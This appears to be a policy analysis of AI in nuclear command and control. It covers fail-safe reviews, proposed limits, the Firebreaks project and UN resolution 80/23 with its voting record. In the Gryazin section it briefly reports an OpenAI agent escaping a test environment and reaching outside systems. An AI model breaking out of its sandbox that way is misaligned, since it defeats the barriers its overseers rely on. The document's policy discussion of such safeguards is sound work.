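The exercises produced more mixed evidence. Many participants chose traditional systems over AI for both data analysis and early warning. They tended to trust the software's advice when it matched what they already believed, and younger participants trusted it more readily. Saltini gives no counts, and experts in a workshop are not leaders in a crisis, so these observations need further study. Participants also asked for a separate warning system, one that doesn't draw on the same AI data, as a practical safeguard.

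Saltini also sketched a way to score the risk of a given system. The score would depend on how reliable the model is, how well people can understand it, where a state uses it, and how much it may do unsupervised. Monitoring equipment health has a low impact, analysing sensor data a moderate one, and suggesting courses of action in a crisis a high one. For the riskiest combinations, Saltini proposed a moratorium until the models become "entirely interpretable". No large language model meets that standard, so for now the moratorium would amount to a ban. For less risky models, Saltini recommended a shared commitment to keep a human in the loop.

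### What a fail-safe review examines

Campaigners rely on a review of safeguards, which they call a fail-safe review, to show whether equipment and procedures would keep people in control if something went wrong. A pledge doesn't show this. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* gives examples of these safeguards: coded locks on the weapons, switches that prevent a detonation even if other safety steps fail, and the rule that no single person can launch or detonate a weapon.

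AI could weaken such safeguards without breaking any of them. The two-person rule protects against one rogue or confused officer, but much less against two officers who trust the same faulty screen. A review could detect this problem by tracing where each officer's information comes from. In *Technological Complexity and Risk Reduction*, Bianco and Paul (2024) used expert workshops to develop a self-assessment framework that governments could use in such a review. It covers AI together with five other technologies, including deepfakes and cyber operations, because Bianco and Paul think the combination creates risks that studying each one alone would miss.

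The idea of a review is older than the worry about AI. At Nunn's urging, the George H. W. Bush administration set up a commission under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the UN. Andreasen, who handled arms control at the White House in the 1990s and now advises NTI, reports in *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* (2024) that in 1992 it authorised more than 50 steps to prevent accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. In his account, a review could go well beyond technical safeguards, to limits on the president's sole authority or a promise not to use nuclear weapons first, but a government that agrees to a "fail-safe review" may have something much smaller in mind.

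Nunn proposed in March 2020 that every nuclear-armed state conduct such a review. In December 2021 Congress ordered the Pentagon to commission one, after the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) had worked with members on the mandate. The law required an independent review of the "safety, security, and reliability" of the weapons and related systems, and the Pentagon said it would include nuclear command and the systems that warn of an attack. NTI staff also wanted reviewers to consult private companies and scientists, and to recommend policy changes as well as technical fixes.

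The review ended in late 2024, and Congress received a briefing. NTI and ELN count this as a success, but their accounts include no findings and don't indicate whether the reviewers looked at machine learning. In 2026 NTI called for a new generation of "AI-informed" reviews in every nuclear-armed country, which suggests it didn't think the last one had settled the matter.

### Taking the idea to London and Beijing

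The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *European Leadership Network–United Kingdom Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025) records a meeting in London on 30 October 2024. British officials there agreed that reviews were valuable but rejected the proposal's central feature, an independent review on the American model. They argued that another layer might be redundant because Britain has a single nuclear weapon system, which its own staff already review continuously, and the United States also checks the arrangements every year under a 1958 treaty.

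The fullest public description of the British process seems to be a 2016 blog post by John Gower, a retired rear admiral who oversaw the British deterrent. Gower wrote that a specialist group examined every weakness, "actual or potential", and was independent of policy pressures. Yet the group worked for Gower, and at the time of the London meeting ministers could not discuss the reviews even with Parliament. Britain may well have the best process of any nuclear power, but outsiders have to rely on the word of the people who run it.

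NTI and the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, a body similar to ELN, took the proposal to Beijing in October 2024 and again a year later. Grandview Institution, a Chinese think tank, hosted both meetings. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *NTI Advances Global Nuclear Fail-Safe in Beijing*, the second delegation included Admiral James Ellis, a former head of US Strategic Command, and also met officials from China's foreign ministry. The campaigners also needed a paper on how to translate "fail-safe" into Chinese.

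They have made less progress with Russia. The European Leadership Network's *Nuclear failsafe review* set out a plan to campaign in Russia, Britain, France and NATO. The workshops the network later listed were with partners in China, India, Pakistan, France and Britain, but none in Russia.

In February 2026 NTI, ELN, the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, Grandview and the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group, a circle of former officials and experts, published a joint statement, *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (2026). They warned that using AI in attack warning, threat assessment and decision-making could increase the risk of nuclear use, and called on all nuclear-armed states to strengthen their safeguards. They also asked the P5 to consider a joint statement supporting fail-safe at the NPT review conference that April.

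The signatories included a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, a former Pakistani army chief, a former commander of India's nuclear forces and Grandview's president, Ren Libo. Such people rarely agree on anything about nuclear weapons. Russia is again barely represented. Igor Ivanov, a former Russian foreign minister, signed the Euro-Atlantic group's 2023 appeal for reviews, but he is not on the 2026 list. The only signatory with a Russian affiliation is an independent researcher listed under both Russia and Greece.

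The request is also softer than NTI's original one. States' efforts "could include" internal reviews, and the word "independent", which the British had resisted, doesn't appear. The statement also contains no request for a human-control pledge. The organisers may have weakened the text to get Chinese and other signatures, though that is a guess.

### The Geneva roundtables

Another group of campaigners tried to work out what a joint P5 promise might contain. The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy held four roundtables for experts from the five countries between 2022 and 2024. The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supported them. Political figures, military officials, AI specialists and academics attended the last roundtable in Geneva in December 2024, three weeks after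 the Lima meeting.

The Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface* (2024) lists three principles discussed at the meeting: human control, AI decisions that operators can understand, and respect for the laws of war. Human control here includes people assessing the output of decision-support software, so it is closer to the 2022 paper than to Lima. A state that uses probabilistic AI to detect threats should have another source to compare with the AI's output, much as American officers compare infrared with radar. The organisers left transparency out of the principles because it would need verification that they thought impractical in the short term.

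The organisers' accounts differ on how much AI to allow. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *High-level Roundtable on the Interface Between Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command* (2025) includes the observation that armed forces should not use neural networks at all, least of all in nuclear systems. Neural networks are the main kind of probabilistic AI, so a rule for cross-checking them would be pointless if nobody used them. The summary reports "several conflicting views" and is not a consensus document, so it is better evidence of what participants proposed than of what five governments would sign.

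The Future of Life Institute and Strategic Foresight Group's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025) turned the principles into a proposal. It called for keeping the launch command physically disconnected from warning and decision-support systems, regular national audits, and a crisis channel for AI malfunctions. The leaders of the P5 would also jointly commit to human responsibility for nuclear decisions and the systems that support them. The two organisations thought this "should be achievable" because all five had already made such statements alone or in small groups. That was optimistic, since China had accepted only the narrow wording and Russia's clearest statement on nuclear weapons came more than a year later. The framework also lists ten obstacles to an agreement, including mistrust, secrecy and the fear of losing an advantage.

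### Gryazin's minimum

Nikita Gryazin, a policy fellow at the European Leadership Network (ELN), has made the most specific attempt to define what the Lima sentence left open. *Beyond the Rome Declaration*, Gryazin's July 2026 ELN commentary on an appeal by Nobel laureates and others, sets out minimum requirements for human control. Decision-makers must know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and stated confidence, and have the authority and time to disregard it.

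A president with six minutes and a machine-written page might meet some of these conditions. A label would show that software had drafted the page, and nobody disputes the president's authority to ignore the page. Challenging its assumptions is harder, because someone on the conference call would have to know them. The main problem is time, because labels and training can't make a missile take longer to arrive. Gryazin therefore favours de-alerting, which means keeping weapons in a state from which crews cannot launch them immediately. Meeting this minimum might thus require a government to change how its forces operate, a much bigger commitment than a sentence in a communiqué.

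The other proposals are easier to accept. Gryazin models them on the Vienna Document, an agreement from the end of the Cold War under which European states, the United States and Canada exchange military information and announce large exercises in advance. States could begin by voluntarily exchanging their national principles for human control, giving notice of exercises that involve autonomous systems, and agreeing on how to contact each other about an AI incident. Diplomats call such steps confidence-building measures. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on two months later is a step in this direction.

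Gryazin also wants states to repeat their fail-safe reviews as the technology changes. Reviewers would test whether someone could corrupt the data or the output, whether a named person is responsible, and whether people can still interrupt an automated process. Gryazin thinks developers' assurances about how a model behaves aren't enough, and cites an OpenAI agent that escaped a test environment and reached outside systems. That incident is a good reason to build barriers that don't depend on the model behaving well, though, as Gryazin says, it doesn't show that a language model could break into nuclear command. ELN is working on such barriers with the Arms Control Association in a project called Firebreaks.

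These are Gryazin's opinions. ELN "holds no formal policy positions", and its staff and authors emphasize different things. Saltini wanted AI companies to help inform the talks, while Oliver Meier, ELN's research director, argued in June 2026 that nobody can rely on those companies to govern the risks they create.

### The argument for starting small

Most arms-control agreements require a state to give up something that a rival might secretly keep, so each side wants proof that the other has complied. A fail-safe review avoids this problem. If Russian engineers fix a fault that could cause a false alarm, Americans are safer and Russia loses nothing, whether or not Washington reviews its own systems. Russia also doesn't have to reveal where the fault was. Participants in the London meeting called reviews "positive sum" for this reason. A state that skips its review or does it badly mainly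 increases its own risk of a disaster and gains no military advantage over states that did theirs properly.

Similar reasoning applies to the promise. No government wants an enemy that might launch missiles because of a software error, and few leaders want to give a machine their own authority. A pledge needs no treaty, new equipment or inspectors. China accepted the Lima sentence while it was refusing to continue nuclear arms talks, so governments may agree to a modest text even when they reject an ambitious one.

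A shared promise also lets officials discuss what counts as control, or which systems the promise covers, without discussing how many warheads anyone has. Even the British officials who doubted that the P5 could do much together saw merit in a joint glossary of terms and best practices. Not all supporters expect this to achieve much. The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *October 2025 in Review* (2025) relays a Korea Times column whose author argues that fail-safe measures cannot replace strategic talks between leaders.

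States have a common interest in avoiding accidents, but they also compete to be faster, and a faster warning system may leave more of the work to software. Saltini found that each of the five powers feared its rivals would adopt advanced AI first.

Critics object that governments are promising only what they already do. Washington, London and Paris said in 2022 that this was already their practice, and Sullivan's account of Lima suggests the same. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* goes further, arguing that nuclear use will always depend on political decisions and that AI will not take over that role, which would mean the pledge rules out something that would not happen anyway.

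War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that the promise is too crude to make anyone safe. It recommends the approach that regulators take to civil nuclear plants. A state would estimate how likely a particular mix of AI and other systems is to cause an accidental launch, and keep that likelihood below a set threshold. By this standard, a state could keep its promise while its warning system became more dangerous, or add software and become safer. The likelihood is hard to estimate because there has never been an accidental nuclear launch from which to calculate a rate.

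Campaigners concede part of this, and Gryazin treats the Lima sentence as an encouraging precedent that still needs more detail. But they reply that present practice may not last as states replace their command systems and warning times shrink. O'Shaughnessy's testimony supports them, since he was a serving commander and was already recommending a smaller human role in detecting missiles. A public promise makes it harder for a government to accept such advice quietly, at least if the promise covers warning as well as the final decision.

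They also answer that the reviews are meant to change practice, and they have better evidence for this. The Kirkpatrick commission produced more than 50 specific steps, and no pledge is publicly known to have led to anything comparable. A review would also be the natural place to attempt the risk estimates that the critics want. But governments can respond to a request for a review as they do to a request for a pledge, by saying they already have one, as the British did. Because no state has to publish its results, outsiders may be unable to tell a thorough review from a superficial one. The public knows that the American review ended in 2024, but not whether it found a problem with the software or whether the Pentagon fixed it.

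## The case for limits on AI inside nuclear command

A fail-safe review might find that officers depend too heavily on one piece of software, but the government could keep using it. The Arms Control Association (ACA) wants nuclear-armed states to agree to ban some uses of AI inside nuclear command. Its staff support the human-control pledge but think it covers too little, because software can shape a decision that a person formally makes. The ACA's *'Skynet' Revisited* describes the outcome they fear, in which people keep the final authority to launch while machines do most of the work of judging the enemy's moves and narrowing the responses.

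### The association and its Firebreaks project

ACA publishes the magazine *Arms Control Today* and lobbies Congress. Daryl Kimball runs it, and Thomas Countryman, who chairs its board, retired from the State Department after 35 years in government. Its aims go well beyond AI. Kimball wants the nuclear powers to cut their arsenals and thinks their reliance on deterrence is unsustainable. ACA would therefore favour some of the limits below even without AI, so governments that value deterrence will probably discount its advice.

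The Arms Control Association set out its position on AI in *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024), by Michael Klare and Xiaodon Liang, published four days before Biden and Xi met in Lima. Klare and Liang wanted every nuclear power to adopt the American "in the loop" policy, but they also described dangers it would not prevent. One is "entanglement", which arises when nuclear and conventional forces share command systems. For example, planning software trained on poor data might draft a limited conventional strike and give too little weight to the risk of escalation. If the strike destroyed a command post that the enemy also used for its nuclear forces, the enemy might conclude that a nuclear attack was coming. This could happen without either government breaking its pledge, because no machine would have made a nuclear decision.

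Liang also coordinates Firebreaks, a project to find practical remedies. A firebreak here is a technical or procedural barrier that stops an AI system's output from leading to nuclear use without human approval. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* says ELN, ACA and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab are running the project with money from the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation. The paper argues that researchers have spent a decade describing how AI could worsen a nuclear crisis, but that their recommendations have been "tentative and scattershot".

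The partners plan to draft a list of specific policy options, test them in tabletop exercises based on American nuclear operations, and then ask experts on other nuclear-armed states whether the same policies would work there. ELN will mostly help with the last step. The project's public description doesn't include a finished list, so for now the best guide to its likely contents is what ACA's staff and contributors have proposed.

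### Shanahan on false confidence

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, is probably the most persuasive advocate of this position because he spent years bringing AI into the American military. He was the founding director of Project Maven, an early Pentagon AI programme, and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (CNAS, *AI, Trust, and the Future of Warfare*, 2026).

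Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, calls automating launch authority one of the gravest risks, but one that governments understand well and can forbid fairly easily. He worries more that AI may create "false confidence" in the information that reaches leaders. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and many more networks and sensors outside nuclear command feed into them. If several of these contain AI, one model's mistake can become the next model's input. The president may then see several systems agree only because they have passed on the same error.

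Leaders may also not know that AI contributed to the information they receive. An intelligence analyst might use a language model to summarise reports on an enemy's conventional forces, for a purpose unrelated to nuclear weapons. Another office might then use the summary in a broader assessment, which nuclear planners consult. Shanahan thinks the risk from such models is underestimated, and more immediate than their distance from nuclear command suggests. He expects AI agents to be even harder to manage, because directing an agent toward a task is easier than enforcing a list of things it must never do.

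His remedies are fairly modest. At a minimum, he wants anyone who uses generative AI in an assessment that supports nuclear options to have to disclose it. He also wants the military to study how AI in neighbouring systems could influence a nuclear decision, and to prohibit particular uses if the combined effects look bad enough. He doesn't want to stop the military from adopting AI, and sees clear value in it for warhead design and weapon safety.

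Shanahan describes no case in which a chain of AI errors has reached a nuclear commander. He bases his argument on how complicated systems tend to fail, and on the fact that no simulation can reproduce the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis. In September 2025 he saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into NC3. Six months later, Strategic Command testified that AI is "integral" to its mission. That doesn't prove Shanahan wrong, but it suggests that such assurances may not last long.

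### Kimball's limits and what they would cost

Kimball made the fullest case for limits in July 2026, in a speech to Nobel laureates and other experts at Castel Gandolfo, near Rome. In a September editorial, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) summarized the problems with the "human in the loop" principle: governments have no agreed definitions, rules or way of holding each other to account, and have held no sustained talks on putting the principle into practice. Kimball urged Trump and Xi to begin such talks at their Washington summit later that month, but they did not.

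Kimball wants AI that assists early warning to have no physical connection to launch authority, so that no software fault or hacker could start a launch without a person involved. Klare and Liang had proposed a similar barrier in 2024, under which a person would have to carry the warning system's output into the command system. The United States would give up little, because NORAD's officers and the president already stand between the sensors and the missiles. The main loss would be the option of speeding up that step later.

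Russia might have to give up more, because even in Yarynich's account of Perimeter, the system itself transfers launch authority to the duty officers. The commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", according to Su and colleagues at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The word "currently" is a good argument for a physical barrier, which would remain in place if a later commander thought differently. But a barrier wouldn't stop a false alarm that an officer believed and passed on.

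Kimball would also bar AI-assisted software from selecting targets for nuclear war plans and from "adaptive targeting", which means revising targets or devising new strikes once a nuclear war has begun. The ban would remove the risk that a president under pressure chooses from strikes that no person designed or fully understands. It would also protect against an enemy who had tampered with the software's data.

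Under Kimball's ban, people would need longer to revise a plan when mobile launchers move. In the meantime the president might have only prepared options, some of them larger than the situation called for. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) lists planning among the areas where AI could make nuclear operations more efficient, as long as people keep the critical decisions. Rautenbach (2022), in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control*, adds that machine learning could reduce human error and bias in a crisis, though it could also raise the chance of nuclear use "subtly and without warning". The ban would prevent the benefit as well as the danger. It also needs a definition of "AI-assisted" that makes clear whether older, rule-based software counts.

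**Regular reporting.** Under this proposal, nuclear-armed states would regularly tell a standing group of government experts which AI tools their command systems use and what safeguards are in place. Kimball builds here on a UN General Assembly resolution of December 2025, which urged these states to publish policies on human control. Reports could reduce the risk that rivals assume the worst. Shanahan thinks that even a mistaken perception that a state is putting AI into nuclear command could be destabilising. However, detailed reports might help an enemy find weak points. Governments would probably start with vague ones, which would reassure nobody.

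**Independent audits.** Kimball's editorial also proposes audits to check that armed forces follow best practice, but doesn't specify who would carry them out. Foreign inspectors are very unlikely. In their March 2025 paper, Su and colleagues point out that AI may not visibly change a weapon, and they consider the access needed for verification "practically impossible" even among cooperating states. Domestic auditors with security clearances are more realistic, and they could catch problems that commanders had missed or preferred not to report. But more people would then know the system's secrets, and foreign governments would still have to take the auditors' word for the result.

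The most ambitious proposal is for states to give up postures that call for prompt nuclear retaliation and agree that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack. Like the de-alerting that Gryazin favours, this would give people time to question a warning, and the other limits lose much of their value without that time.

Kimball's most useful limit is also the one governments are least likely to accept, because it would require them to give up the most. The United States would have to risk losing its silo-based missiles. A sole-purpose policy would also rule out threats that Washington and Moscow have both made. The 2018 US posture review allowed for a nuclear response to major non-nuclear attacks, and Russia's 2024 doctrine covers aggression by a non-nuclear state backed by a nuclear-armed one. In October 2025 Su and colleagues found that states seemed to be holding more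 firmly to launch on warning, despite the debate among experts.

Detailed rules can also put off states without nuclear weapons, some of which think that regulating decisions about nuclear use makes that use seem legitimate. US officials told Saltini in confidence that this was why the State Department dropped the 2022 clause from its declaration on military AI. Kimball tries to avoid the problem by pairing the limits with demands for disarmament. This makes the package more attractive to those states but harder to sell to the nuclear powers.

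### One ranked list under five rules

Suppose satellites and radar report several missiles heading for an American base abroad. A program takes the warning data directly, combines it with intelligence on the enemy's forces and produces four options for the president: wait, strike back with conventional weapons, launch a small nuclear strike, or launch a large one. It also chooses the targets and ranks the small nuclear strike first. The head of Strategic Command reads out the list, and the president picks the small nuclear strike and confirms the order with the code on their authentication card.

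| Rule | Is the system allowed? | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow wording: human control over the decision | Yes | Nothing, because the president decided |
| Broad wording: human control of all actions critical to informing and executing the decision | Unclear | If ranking is "critical", officers must be able to check and change it |
| Warning AI has no physical link to launch authority | Yes, if the program cannot send orders | Nothing |
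| A person carries warning output into the command system | No | An officer must assess the warning and enter the result |
| No AI selection of targets or adaptive targeting | No | People must choose the targets and write the options |

The physical barrier makes no difference here, because this program only needed to persuade someone who could send an order. The fourth rule helps if the warning is false and the officer notices, but if the missiles are real, the officer enters the data and the same list appears.

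Only the ban on AI targeting affects the list itself, and a planner could get around it. Officers could write all four plans in peacetime, including the targets, and have the program rank them. Kimball's rule, read literally, might allow this because the program would no longer select targets, even though it would still recommend a nuclear strike. Kimball has warned about menus that algorithms devise, so a ban on ranking would fit the proposal's purpose, but the proposal doesn't include one. Hruby and Miller's rule that software must always offer a non-nuclear option wouldn't help either, since this list has two.

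Under Shanahan's disclosure rule, the president would at least know where the ranking came from. The president could then ask the head of Strategic Command for a separate opinion, ideally formed before anyone had seen the program's ranking.

### Whether anyone can separate "informing" from "deciding"

One objection to all such rules is that modern command systems have no clear boundary between providing information and making decisions. By the time a president sees four options, software and staff have already made many small decisions by discarding others. The Pentagon is blurring the boundary further with its plan for a single network to connect all the armed services, which includes integration with NC3 where "appropriate". Klare and Liang quote a former Air Force official who said that nuclear operations require "seamless integration of conventional and nuclear forces".

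A launch decision also takes shape over years. In the American system, Strategic Command and the regional commands nominate, vet and select targets, and the defense secretary approves the plans long before any crisis. A president with a few minutes to decide mostly chooses among options settled earlier. If software helped to shape those options, a rule that covers only the final minutes would not limit its influence on them.

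This is a serious problem for the broad wording, which depends on knowing which actions are "critical to informing" a decision. Some other rules don't depend on that distinction. In the February 2025 brief, Saltini sets the threshold that an AI failure must never have catastrophic consequences. Whether a system meets it depends on much the same factors as Saltini's 2023 risk score, and on the system's backups.

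Using an AI model to recognise missile launches in satellite images for early warning creates a high risk if nobody can explain its results and no second system checks them. The same model could be useful if engineers had largely dealt with its errors and its exposure to hacking, and if it worked alongside an independent system. Under Saltini's test, these two uses carry different risks, although the model is "informing" a decision in both. Under the same test, a model's tendency to invent things may even be useful in war games, where strange scenarios are good practice and nobody launches real weapons.

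Proving that a system meets the threshold is difficult. Saltini acknowledges that errors in intelligence or conventional systems outside NC3 can spread into it, and Shanahan doubts that anyone can simulate the whole system. A government could set the threshold in good faith and still misjudge whether a system meets it.

In March 2025, Su and colleagues at SIPRI proposed two tiers of limits. All nuclear-armed states would make a general promise of human control. Under that promise, specific technical limits would apply to particular command or delivery systems, and governments would update them as the technology changed. The researchers doubted that fixed technical ceilings would last, because models improve too quickly. They also expected resistance from states that see AI as a way to catch up with a stronger rival.

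Their October paper considers which functions such a list might cover. Most discussion concerns warning, targeting and decision support. The debate on autonomous weapons offers a model for choosing which actions in these areas must stay in human hands. In that debate, the International Committee of the Red Cross defined control by two critical functions, selecting a target and attacking it. A 2024 UN report on the debate goes further and lists what the operator must be able to do, such as limit a system's targets, change its mission or switch it off. For the program that ranks strikes, a similar rule would name the officer who may reject the ranking and require that the officer have another way to produce one. Such a list would be somewhat arbitrary, but officers could follow it without settling when a program stops merely informing a decision.

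No rule about nuclear command would cover every way AI could affect nuclear decisions. In 2024 and 2025, Ukraine used AI-guided drones to damage Russian early-warning radars and strategic bombers, which Russia's nuclear decisions depend on. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so none of the pledges apply to it. For such cases, Su and colleagues suggest rules about behaviour, modelled on the 1972 agreement that helped American and Soviet ships avoid dangerous incidents at sea. One advantage of these rules is that each side can often see whether the other is following them.

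The objection therefore weakens a promise that relies on the word "informing" much more than it weakens barriers and lists. Even an integrated network has places where one system passes data to another, and engineers can require a person to act there. They can't guarantee that the person will think independently, which depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement. Researchers have tested this bias in experiments. The barriers will also become more expensive as integration proceeds. Klare and Liang's cheapest proposal is for the Pentagon to reproduce the human checks of its old systems in the new ones and leave out software that nuclear command doesn't need.

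### What AI companies should do

Supporters of limits disagree about how much to expect from the companies that build the models. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) reports seven principles from a conference on nuclear and biological security. One is that AI developers "must contribute to anticipatory risk governance", and the principles also cover companies' choices about their models. The Castel Gandolfo meeting also tried to involve the industry. Jason Pruet, an OpenAI representative, sat on Kimball's panel, according to the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026), and the meeting's final appeal asked both developers and governments to act.

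Oliver Meier's *Want to prevent nuclear war caused by AI?* (European Leadership Network, 2026) responds to a speech that Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave at the Vatican in May, after Pope Leo XIV published an encyclical on AI. Olah said that commercial and political incentives sometimes conflict with doing the right thing, and that people outside those incentives must insist that it be done. Meier considered this an evasion of responsibility. He also criticised Olah for saying nothing about war, even though Anthropic had refused a Pentagon demand to abandon its principles on human control in warfare. Meier concluded that governments must impose the rules.

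One seven-minute speech is thin evidence about a whole industry. Olah's point, as Meier reports it, is also fairly close to Meier's own, since a company that asks outsiders to hold it to account is arguably describing the need for regulation. But Meier is right that voluntary commitments are a weak basis for nuclear safety, because a company can change its policy when its leadership or contracts change.

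The other campaigners mostly fall between these views. Kimball cites Meier and agrees that company leaders "cannot be counted on", but thinks they have a moral duty to help. Shanahan wants the companies' experts to support the military's studies. Gryazin argues that developers should provide transparency, access for testers and systems that people can monitor and halt, but that states bear the main responsibility in nuclear operations because they control the weapons and the command systems.

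Gryazin's division seems the most workable, because companies know how their models fail, but secrecy will keep most of them away from the systems where failure matters most. Companies also lose their influence over a model once anyone can download it. In 2024 the Chinese military adapted a language model that the American company Meta had released publicly into a tool for intelligence analysis and decision support. Meta's rules could not prevent this, and only the Chinese government could have decided how close the tool could come to nuclear command.

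## The case for binding law and abolition

The proposals so far all depend on nuclear-armed governments choosing to limit themselves. Most other governments have no part in that choice, though a nuclear war would harm many of their countries through fallout and failed harvests. In October 2025, South Africa told the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, that it was unjustifiable for the majority of states, which have bound themselves not to acquire nuclear weapons, to have to bear the consequences of their use. The *First Committee Monitor*, a newsletter from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, quotes the speech and notes that more delegations than ever were worried about AI in nuclear command. Mozambique warned that "most of today's safeguards predate the age of algorithmic warfare".

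These governments, and the campaigners who work with them, make two separate claims. The first is that human control over nuclear launch should be a legal duty, because a president can easily drop a predecessor's political promise. A government could accept this and still intend to keep its arsenal for ever. The second is that even perfect human control would leave most of the danger in place, since people can start a nuclear war without help from software. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has called the total elimination of nuclear weapons "the only guarantee they will never be used again", as allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026) reports.

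### Resolution 80/23

The UN General Assembly first took up the subject in resolution 80/23 of 1 December 2025, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico submitted the draft that October, and the Assembly's record lists ten more sponsors, including Brazil, Indonesia and Ireland. Mexico led the consultations, and Egypt thanked it in the committee for doing so, according to a United Nations transcript.

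All six original sponsors of the resolution belong to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), which bans the weapons outright. The Soviet Union, Britain and the United States carried out nuclear tests in what are now two of these countries, Kazakhstan and Kiribati. The resolution therefore came from governments that want abolition, and its preamble begins by calling elimination the "only absolute guarantee" against nuclear use. As a compromise, it then accepts that the world urgently needs measures to reduce the risk until elimination, but adds that these "are not a substitute for nuclear disarmament".

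The preamble also says that AI in nuclear command could weaken human control, distort the information leaders receive and shorten their time to respond, particularly in launch decisions. It adds that the software could malfunction, be hacked or produce "hallucinations", false outputs that look real. The only benefits it mentions are for disarmament, such as using AI to verify that a state has dismantled its weapons.

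The sponsors also note what Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima and urge other states to make "similar explicit declarations". They then quote the broad wording of 2022 but attribute it only to France and the United Kingdom, without explaining why they omit the United States, which signed the same working paper. American diplomats may not have wanted the mention, since the Trump administration didn't restate the broad promise until May 2026, but that is a guess. The Assembly quotes both the narrow and broad wordings without saying which it prefers.

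Four operative paragraphs follow:

1. The Assembly "demands" that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, with or without AI, until nuclear weapons are gone.
2. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that affirm this control and put it into practice. The policies should also rule out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". States should voluntarily inform other governments about them, as far as national security allows.
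3. It stresses the need for disarmament bodies and treaty meetings to develop common understandings and confidence-building measures.
4. It puts the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's next session, which opened in September 2026.

The demand in paragraph 1 is wider than the Lima sentence because it covers the whole command system, not just the decision. It is also wider than the 2022 paper in one respect, since a government can't avoid it by deciding that some step isn't "critical". But the Assembly can't enforce such a demand, and it left "control" and "oversight" undefined.

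Paragraph 2 is more specific, but it addresses only "nuclear-weapon States", a term that, read strictly, excludes India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan. Paragraph 1 does not specify any states, so it applies to all nine that have nuclear weapons.

The resolution doesn't settle the harder cases. A program that ranks a small nuclear strike first among a president's four options doesn't "autonomously initiate" a decision, because the president still makes it. Paragraph 1 might cover the program, but only if nobody oversaw it, and a government could say that the officer who read out the list did. Russia's Perimeter is easier to judge. The automatic trigger Korobushin described would plainly violate paragraph 2, while Yarynich's version, with officers deciding in a bunker, probably would not.

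Paragraph 4, which put the subject on the Assembly's agenda, may matter more than it appears to. Russia had objected that the nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves before the Assembly did. The sponsors could now raise it again without first winning that argument.

### The votes

The First Committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) dates the vote to 6 November, but NHK's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025) reported it on 1 November, so the earlier date is more likely. The full Assembly adopted the resolution a month later by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions.

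No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it, together with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). China, India and Pakistan abstained. Britain, France and China withheld their support even though the resolution quotes a promise by Britain and France and another by Xi. Their stated objections were to the resolution's content or timing, not to human control itself.

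Other votes in the same session help explain the opposition. These are the Assembly's totals, from the UN's account and Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025).

| Subject of the resolution | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear command (80/23) | 118 | 9 | 44 |
| Support for the TPNW | 119 | 45 | 12 |
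| A convention banning the use of nuclear weapons | 116 | 50 | 11 |
| Military AI in general | 167 | 5 | 5 |
| Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 |

The first three resolutions each won just under 120 votes, which suggests that mostly the same states supported all of them, but the numbers against were very different. Forty-five states opposed the resolution on the TPNW, and at least 36 of those did not vote against the one on human control. Many governments that reject a ban on nuclear weapons, including some that rely on an ally's arsenal for protection, were evidently unwilling to oppose the idea that people should control these weapons. These abstainers are probably the most promising audience for campaigners.

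The last two rows suggest that adding the word "nuclear" lost the sponsors about 50 votes. Britain and France voted against 80/23 but didn't oppose the resolution on military AI in general, so they seem to accept UN discussion of the technology, at least when it excludes their own deterrents. The United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea opposed both resolutions.

Mennesson and Harjani of RSIS, a school of international affairs in Singapore, argued in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026) that four of the five recognised nuclear powers voted against resolution 80/23, a non-binding text, because they expected it to create standards for their behaviour. That is plausible, but governments also vote against resolutions simply because they dislike the drafting or the sponsors. Mennesson and Harjani are more convincing when they describe the resolution as a reference point for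 later talks. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, from the Indian think tank ORF, is less enthusiastic. It calls the resolution a cautious move toward risk reduction, limited by rivalry between the powers and by the split between nuclear-armed and non-nuclear states.

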